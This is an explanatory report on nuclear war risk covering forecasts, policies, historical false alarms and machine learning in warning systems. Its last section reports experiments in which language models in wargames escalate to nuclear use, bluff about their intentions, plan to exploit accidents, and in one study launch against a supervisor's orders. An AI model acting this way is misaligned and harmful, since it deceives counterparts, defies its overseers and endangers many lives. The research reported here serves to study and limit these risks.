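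Williams and colleagues also asked which conflict was most likely to cause a catastrophe. A conflict between Russia and NATO came first, but participants spread the risk fairly evenly across it and conflicts between China and the United States, on the Korean peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran. Experts who chose to answer questions on Korea gave it a median of 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from the other experts. Korea was the only region where specialists differed significantly from the rest.

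The median expert would triple their forecast of the risk of nuclear war if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year, and more than double it if China invaded Taiwan. The median forecast for the chance of such an invasion by 2030 was 25 per cent. An accidental nuclear explosion would leave the median forecast of nuclear war unchanged, and about 15 per cent of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might push governments to act.

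### Policies, including one on AI

The survey covered six general policies. Participants estimated how much each would reduce the risk of a catastrophe and how likely governments were to adopt it.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications between all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
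| Reviews by each nuclear state of how it could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in NC3, with a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| An end to the US president's sole launch authority | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| A treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

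The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected a cut of 42 per cent. These estimates are opinions, since nobody has tried the policies in this form. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans toward limiting arsenals, whereas some experts think stronger arsenals would make a catastrophe less likely. Lowther and McGiffin would probably want different options. About one in ten participants thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it could slow a response and weaken deterrence.

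Williams and colleagues asked participants for the probability that every declared nuclear state would promise by 2030 to keep humans in control of launches. They also asked about the AI policy in the table, but not about how much AI adds to the danger. Under that policy, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would agree on a way to assess AI in NC3 and suspend the riskiest uses. Experts considered it the most likely of the six to be adopted, and no participant thought it would increase the risk.

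An expert who expects the AI policy to cut the risk by a fifth presumably thinks that AI in NC3 would otherwise account for at least a fifth of it. The median superforecaster expected a cut of 7 per cent, which suggests much less concern. But participants gave these answers in the summer of 2024, before today's AI systems existed, before India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in 2025 and before New START expired.

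### Why forecasters disagree so much

The Carnegie researchers looked at the disagreement more closely in a pilot study. In 2024, they brought together 36 subject experts and skilled forecasters for three one-day workshops on possible wars between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each group considered four crises set in 2029, in each of which 25 people had already been killed. Participants estimated the chance of each further step of escalation, up to a nuclear strike on an American state.

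For one crisis with China, the highest estimate of the chance of such a strike was about a hundred billion billion times the lowest, a difference of 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimate would mean a strike after 11 seconds on average, while another's would mean a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Multiplying probabilities explains some of this variation. A 10 per cent chance at each of five steps gives an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while a 1 per cent chance at each gives 1 in 10 billion. Williams and colleagues probably got a narrower range partly because they asked for one overall number. People may well answer that question with a round figure such as 1 or 5 per cent, whereas multiplying several small probabilities can produce a number that nobody would have chosen directly.

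But the participants also disagreed about how a war would unfold. On average, each assigned 70 to 75 per cent of the probability of a strike to a single route, but for every crisis, participants favoured at least five different routes. Their field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was. Because they disagreed so much, the Carnegie Endowment could not tell whether a crisis with North Korea, Russia or China was the most dangerous.

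The pilot was more useful for finding neglected precautions. Participants' figures implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that the other side's nuclear alert, if it happened, would come before another 100 people had died. Governments might therefore reduce the danger by discouraging early alerts, which they understand better than the later steps because alerts have happened before. The researchers also want intelligence agencies to give leaders a range with any nuclear forecast. In a crisis, a president who hears only "50 per cent" could easily miss that the advisers behind the figure disagree.

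### Newer surveys

More recent surveys mostly measure what share of people expect a nuclear war, which is easy to mistake for the probability of one. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036*. It found that 22 per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, while 78 per cent expected no use, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. Among those who expected nuclear use, 60 per cent named Russia, 42 per cent North Korea and 34 per cent the United States.

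The 22 per cent is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, not the probability they gave it. If all of them had put the chance at 40 per cent, none would have expected it to happen. If each person answered yes only when they put the chance above 50 per cent, the average probability in the group could be anywhere from 11 to 61 per cent. The large change from the previous year could reflect many people moving from just above 50 per cent to just below it.

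Public polls also need careful interpretation. In a February 2026 Politico poll, 46 per cent of Americans thought a world war was likely within five years. *How realistic are the fears of World War III?* (2026), a column in the Cyprus Mail, reported this result and put the actual probability close to zero, but gave no calculation.

In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health up to 2100. As Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, the commission compared threats by the years of healthy life people could lose to them. An unlikely threat can rank high on this measure if it would be very harmful.

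### Testing Mueller and Waltz

The table shows how well different levels of risk fit the long peace that Mueller and Waltz rely on, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Annual risk | Source of the figure | Chance of 81 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Superforecasters | 96% | 5% |
| 0.26% | Experts | 81% | 23% |
| 0.53% | Public | 65% | 41% |
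| 1.2% | Laplace's rule | 38% | 70% |
| 3.6% | Upper limit from the record | 5% | 97% |

The absence of nuclear war so far barely helps to choose between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts', because both groups would have expected no war. The world would need more than 1,400 years without nuclear war before that record was 20 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

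The table shows that a long peace is consistent with a substantial risk of nuclear war, although Waltz found it odd that a peaceful past led people to expect one. At the experts' rate, 81 years of peace was the likely result, yet the chance of a catastrophe in the next century is still nearly one in four. Even at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, which Bunn uses to show how small risks add up, the chance over a century is almost 10 per cent.

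The record can't show whether Waltz or Mueller is right about deterrence either, because both views predict few or no nuclear wars. Mueller's evidence from Soviet-led war plans is more useful. It makes a deliberate Soviet invasion look less likely, but it has much less bearing on the chance of a war that begins with a false alarm or a misjudged crisis.

Even a sceptic who accepts the superforecasters' 1 per cent has to decide how much prevention is worth. Their estimate works out to about a 0.05 per cent annual chance of at least 10 million deaths, or an average of at least 5,000 deaths a year. The experts' estimate implies an average of at least 26,000. Those averages could justify considerable spending on precautions that work, but they don't show that the trillions Mueller criticises paid for such precautions.

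## What false alarms show about machines and their operators

Nobody has started a nuclear war by mistake, so the best evidence about that danger comes from false alarms. Writers on AI and nuclear weapons often cite five of them. In four, a machine reported missiles that did not exist. In the fifth, a radar detected a real rocket, but nobody had told its crew to expect one. Declassified records and later research have corrected the popular versions of several of these stories, mostly making them less dramatic.

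### The Moon, 1960

In 1960 the United States finished a radar at Thule, Greenland, to watch for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and a computer used the echoes to work out each missile's path and where it would land. The Air Force had asked for a system that would ignore meteors and atmospheric effects.

On 5 October, days after the radar began operating, the Moon rose into the beams. Its echoes set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, officers treated the alarm as false because the computer did not predict where any missiles would land. The Moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, by which time a missile could already have hit its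 target.

The popular version is more alarming. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes signals that a massive Soviet attack was under way "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Both accounts may be right, since the top alarm level could have meant that degree of certainty, but nothing in Ray's history suggests that anyone at NORAD believed the warning.

Engineers stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other things still caused false reports. Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas were next, and after engineers dealt with those, satellites and their debris began setting off both beams.

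### Test data, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. Engineers had been testing software on NORAD's computers with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get the money. Afterwards it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million.

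*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of a false alarm to President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally, and neither they nor the satellites had detected any. A conference of senior officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes. Even so, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

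Accounts disagree about what NORAD believed after eight minutes. A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that it had become confident there was no attack. The second account fits Brown's memo much better.

The most famous story about this alarm may be about a different one. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say other sensors showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because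 that alarm began in the middle of the night in Washington and came from a fault that turned zeros into 2s.

### A faulty chip, 1980

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC sent its crews to their bombers and told them to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles too.

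Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarm for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s.

Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

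- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's staff had no way to see what their own computers were sending out. NORAD later gave them a screen that showed this and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. These changes probably helped more than replacing the chip, since other faults in the same equipment could have had the same effect. It is not certain that the chip was to blame. The false warnings returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce them, but in July, in a sentence Carter marked with an exclamation mark, Brown told him that the suspect circuit could not be made to fail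 again in tests.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Soviet warning satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, where their designers expected the atmosphere to absorb most of the stray sunlight. Just after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, the system's computer falsely reported one missile launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the Sun, a satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up, so that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

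Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the satellite centre, had to decide whether the warning was real. Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack under Operation RYAN, and the NATO exercise Able Archer was due that autumn. But Petrov judged the alarm false. He thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew, as Chatham House notes, that the warning system was patchy.

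On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the article about the clouds, praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it prevented a war, though people often credit Petrov with saving the world. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed this one. The Soviet Union also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before firing. Podvig thinks the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to receive a launch order.

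Podvig's case is strong, although nobody can be sure how frightened leaders would have behaved. His argument also depends on a Soviet policy that other countries may not share. In a country that might launch on warning, such as the United States, an officer in Petrov's position would have one less safeguard above him.

### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. The rocket's speed and path resembled those of a missile launched from an American submarine. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped, because Russian officers feared that a single missile might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before the main attack.

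The crews took about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was heading away from Russia. By then, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the alarm had reached President Boris Yeltsin, who told the press the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, later told Congress that the Russians had gone on "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

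According to Russia Matters, a website on Russian–American relations, an American expert wrote that a global nuclear war had almost started, while Podvig thinks the danger has been seriously exaggerated. The dispute affects the risk estimate of Barrett and colleagues because this was their only case of a leader considering a launch after a false warning. If Yeltsin never seriously considered one, the incident was less dangerous, yet their formula would raise the estimated chance that a leader in that situation would launch from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2.

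### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, shows how much an alarm's meaning depends on what people already believe. Suppose satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a serious false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If p is the chance of an attack that day before the alarm:

chance that the alarm is real = 0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.001 × (1 − p))

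On a calm day, the chance of an attack might be one in a million. In a million such days there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, the same alarm from the same satellites implies a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real.

Leaders who reason this way aren't necessarily irrational, because a crisis can be a good reason to expect an attack. But the accuracy of their conclusion depends on their initial estimate of the danger. An estimate of 1 in 100 each day is very pessimistic, since it implies a 26 per cent chance of an attack within a month. If the true daily chance were 1 in 1,000, the alarm would mean roughly an even chance of attack, but leaders who had assumed 1 in 100 would put it at 91 per cent.

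A second sensor helps a great deal. The table is based on the assumption that a radar is as reliable as the satellites and that its errors are independent of theirs.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After a satellite alarm | If radar also reports an attack | If radar reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

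If radar detected no missiles, a frightened leader's estimate of the chance of a real attack would fall from 91 per cent to 9 per cent. That is a strong reason to wait for the radar, though a 9 per cent chance of attack is still worrying.

The real American system gave more false alarms than the one in the example. In 1979 and 1980, it had a serious one roughly every 150 days. At that rate, a leader who first put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent should raise it to 60 per cent after a satellite alarm, because frequent false alarms make each alarm weaker evidence.

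### Safeguards or luck

Officials mostly concluded that the system had worked. Brown told Carter that it corrected errors before they could spread dangerously, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that the human part had made up for the faulty electronics. Conference records support this view. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 brief conferences about harmless signals or changes to sensors, and another 147 about possible threats. By October 1980, they had taken only four alarms from those two years to the next level, which brings in more senior officers, and had never taken one to the last level, which brings in the president.

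Others think the timing of the alarms was lucky. Sagan argues that those of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse during a serious dispute with Moscow, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since the Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year, or about one a week, according to a 1980 briefing paper published by the National Security Archive. The faulty chip also produced numbers that were obviously wrong. If it had sent the same believable number to every command post, officers would have lost two of their three clues that the alarm was false.

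Some alarms also leave little time for checking. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine missile off the Oregon coast. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, said afterwards that it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

All five alarms ended safely, so a more useful comparison is how many safeguards were left when someone stopped each one. In 1979 and 1980, working sensors contradicted the display, and nobody had yet asked the US president for a decision. In 1983, several levels of command and a policy of waiting stood between Petrov and a launch. In 1995, the alarm reached the Russian president. The record supports the officials fairly well for the first four alarms and less well for the last.

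But none of the five involved the worst combination, in which two kinds of sensor wrongly agree during an acute crisis. The public record may also be missing some bad cases. Hardly anyone knew for many years that false warnings had occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. The repairs of the early 1980s did not end the problem either. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO, Congress's auditor, expected the repairs to prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 failures but warned that no system could cover every exception. In 1985 the GAO found that false events "have not stopped".

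### What machine learning could catch and what it could add

Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reject false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a heat signal with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is giving strange readings. In 1980, American satellites were already comparing signals with those from earlier Soviet launches, so machine learning would improve an old method.

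It would have helped with some of the five alarms more than others.

| Alarm | Could machine learning have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Yes, with recordings of earlier moonrises, but the radar was only days old |
| Test data, 1979 | Probably not from the display alone, because the data imitated an attack |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes, but so could a simple rule comparing messages with the sensors |
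| Sunlight, 1983 | Yes, with a few years of recordings, but the system had entered service that year |
| Research rocket, 1995 | It might have worked out the rocket's path sooner, but it could not have supplied the missing notice |

The 1979 alarm is the most worrying of these for machine learning. No mass nuclear attack has ever happened, so engineers would have to use simulations to train a system to recognise one. If a simulated attack then leaked into the live data, it might match the training examples better than a real attack would.

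No one can measure what share of real attacks a system would detect either, so the 99 per cent in the Bayes example would also have to come from simulations. Engineers can measure the rate of false alarms, but slowly. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a serious false alarm to be confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 days. They can speed this up by running new software on old recordings, but this won't reveal problems with new sensors or unrecorded conditions.

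Better software would also make the remaining false alarms more convincing. If it cut serious false alarms to 1 day in 10,000, an alarm on a calm day would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real, ten times the earlier figure. The better software would still be an improvement unless people became more than ten times as likely to act on each alarm. Automation bias could have that effect, since an officer would have less reason to distrust the system than Petrov had to distrust his.

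The greatest danger is probably a fault that affects both sensors. In the table, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm together raise the chance of attack from one in a million to 49 per cent. But if one program processes both sets of data and a single error causes both alarms, the radar adds no information, and the chance is still about 1 in 1,000, as it was after the satellite alarm alone. A president who believed the two sensors had agreed independently would overestimate the danger by a factor of nearly 500. Command posts could guard against this by continuing to receive each sensor's data directly, bypassing the shared software, as SAC did in 1980.

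## How language models act in simulated nuclear crises

Software in a warning system helps officers judge whether an attack is real. A language model could influence the next decision, how to respond. Researchers have no real cases to study, so they put models into simulated crises. In some experiments a model leads a country for many turns, while in others it answers a single question. The results depend heavily on the set-up, and the same model can launch nuclear weapons almost every time in one test and almost never in another.

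### The early experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. Tangermann, in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, quotes part of its reasoning: "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

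Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected their choices. But the game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, so the study is only indirect evidence about nuclear war.

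*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5. Better reasoning didn't solve the problem, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's tournament

The most detailed experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

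The two countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a cautious president who worries about looking weak. Beta has 347 warheads but a much larger army, and its leader likes taking risks. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a report that the enemy is about to strike first.

Every turn has three phases:

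- **Reflection:** the model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
- **Forecast:** it predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
- **Decision:** it announces what it intends to do, which Payne calls a signal, and then chooses an action, which can be different.

Both sides move at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. They choose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder and which range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead wins the game.

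The models often bluffed. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further at every level of conflict.

Nuclear-level actions, including threats, also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. With rates this high, 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. The models could have admitted an accident in a public statement, but in several passages that Payne quotes, they planned to exploit it. Gemini wrote that one accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to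 secure its gains.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use or beyond. In 16, at least one side went as far as threatening to destroy cities. The table shows how often each model reached these levels.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
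| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The widely reported 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often a nuclear attack took place. Payne counts every action from a limited strike upward, but two of those actions are only threats. He reports three cases in which a side threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so as few as 17 games, still a large majority, may have included an actual attack.

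All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on turn 4 of the scenario in which the enemy seemed about to strike first. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. One of these began as several strikes on military targets, which GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited". Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them.

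Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of those at or above limited nuclear use. When Claude played against itself, each side considered the other's threats highly credible, but the game still reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. This was a single game, but it shows that credible threats do not always keep the peace.

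### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at that point won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

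GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games and reached limited nuclear use or higher in all of them. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then made a limited nuclear strike and won the mining rights.

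GPT-5.2's opponents failed to predict its attacks. In two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would back away from its threats, as it often had, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. A model advising a real government could make the same mistake by assuming that an enemy that had shown restraint in the past would keep doing so.

GPT-5.2 played only twelve games, four of them open-ended. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those losses. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them much more alarming. In one, the leader was told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

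The game also ended at a deadline, so a side that used nuclear weapons on the last turn could not suffer retaliation afterward. A real president may have only ten minutes to decide, but the war continues after the decision. The tournament is good evidence that GPT-5.2's restraint depends on the circumstances, but much weaker evidence about what it would do in a hurry against an enemy that could still retaliate.

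### The game or the model

None of the models chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when they were losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

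The game's rules may explain much of the models' behavior. A player gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and the score didn't count deaths. The alliance scenario warned that backing down would drive allies away. One rule rewarded the first use of a nuclear weapon, because threats against cities gained much less territory until a player had used one. Under these rules, conceding would usually have been a mistake for a player trying to win. The models didn't see the scores, but they saw the results of earlier turns.

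League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore found some support for this explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which used a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the models set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. But each version was run only a few times, and the models also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson propose several hundred runs with one model to test the two differences separately.

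Other games also suggest that the rules matter. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports a nuclear rate of 78 per cent in a two-player strategy game. Models tended to build a uranium economy and a silo, then launch as soon as they were ready. The paper calls the failure of deterrence "largely mechanical". But *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes model-run games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most wars ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

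Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation with wargames, offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). They argue that models learn from a biased sample of writing. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with far less on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

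The games' rules and biased training texts could both help explain why the models escalate. The rules can't be the only cause, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played a full 40 turns of Payne's game without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. Biased training texts alone can't explain why League and Dawson's models avoided war until they had a reason to win.

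### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested models without a game. Their benchmark contains 151 scenarios, of which 76 are about escalation. In these, a model recommends one of five actions to a nuclear-armed country:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
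- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios, and in some versions they added sentences that increased the pressure. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In all, they collected about 380,000 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

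The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments in this section, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

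| Experiment | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Limited nuclear use or higher 17% of the time |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country until a final turn | Limited nuclear use or higher in every game |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy that can't retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

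Part of the gap exists because a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. But a model that used one on 2 per cent of its turns would do so in only about 26 per cent of 15-turn games. The rest of the gap must come from the stories, the rules and the goal of winning.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who disliked the first answer could ask again and might get a different one. Consistency alone wouldn't make a model safe, though, since Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

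Three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations modestly more often when told that their country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of such recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A multiple-choice test can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Models that rejected the listed options often proposed combining them or adding conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. Escalation results are also a poor guide to how models answer other nuclear questions. Gemini was the model most likely to recommend no escalation in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms control in 69 per cent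 of its answers.

### Prompting in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decision. The model advises a country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round contest over a resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons, while its opponent has none and can't retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or ethics.

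Touchent, a researcher at Sorbonne University and the French institute INRIA, wrote versions in which Alpha was losing, level or winning easily. In the winning version, a strong conventional move also guaranteed victory, so a launch was pointless. The table shows how often each model launched. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

| Model | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
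|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83% | 93% | 100% | 87% |

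The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more restrained in Japanese, mostly in cases where a launch was unnecessary. When Alpha was losing, Claude Sonnet still launched 90 per cent of the time in Japanese, though Claude Opus's launch rate fell from 90 per cent to 43 per cent. The other five models launched most of the time in either language.

The language in which the model reasoned seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the winning version in English and told it which language to reason in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With the same English prompt and no such instruction, it launched 40 per cent of the time, so the seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate.

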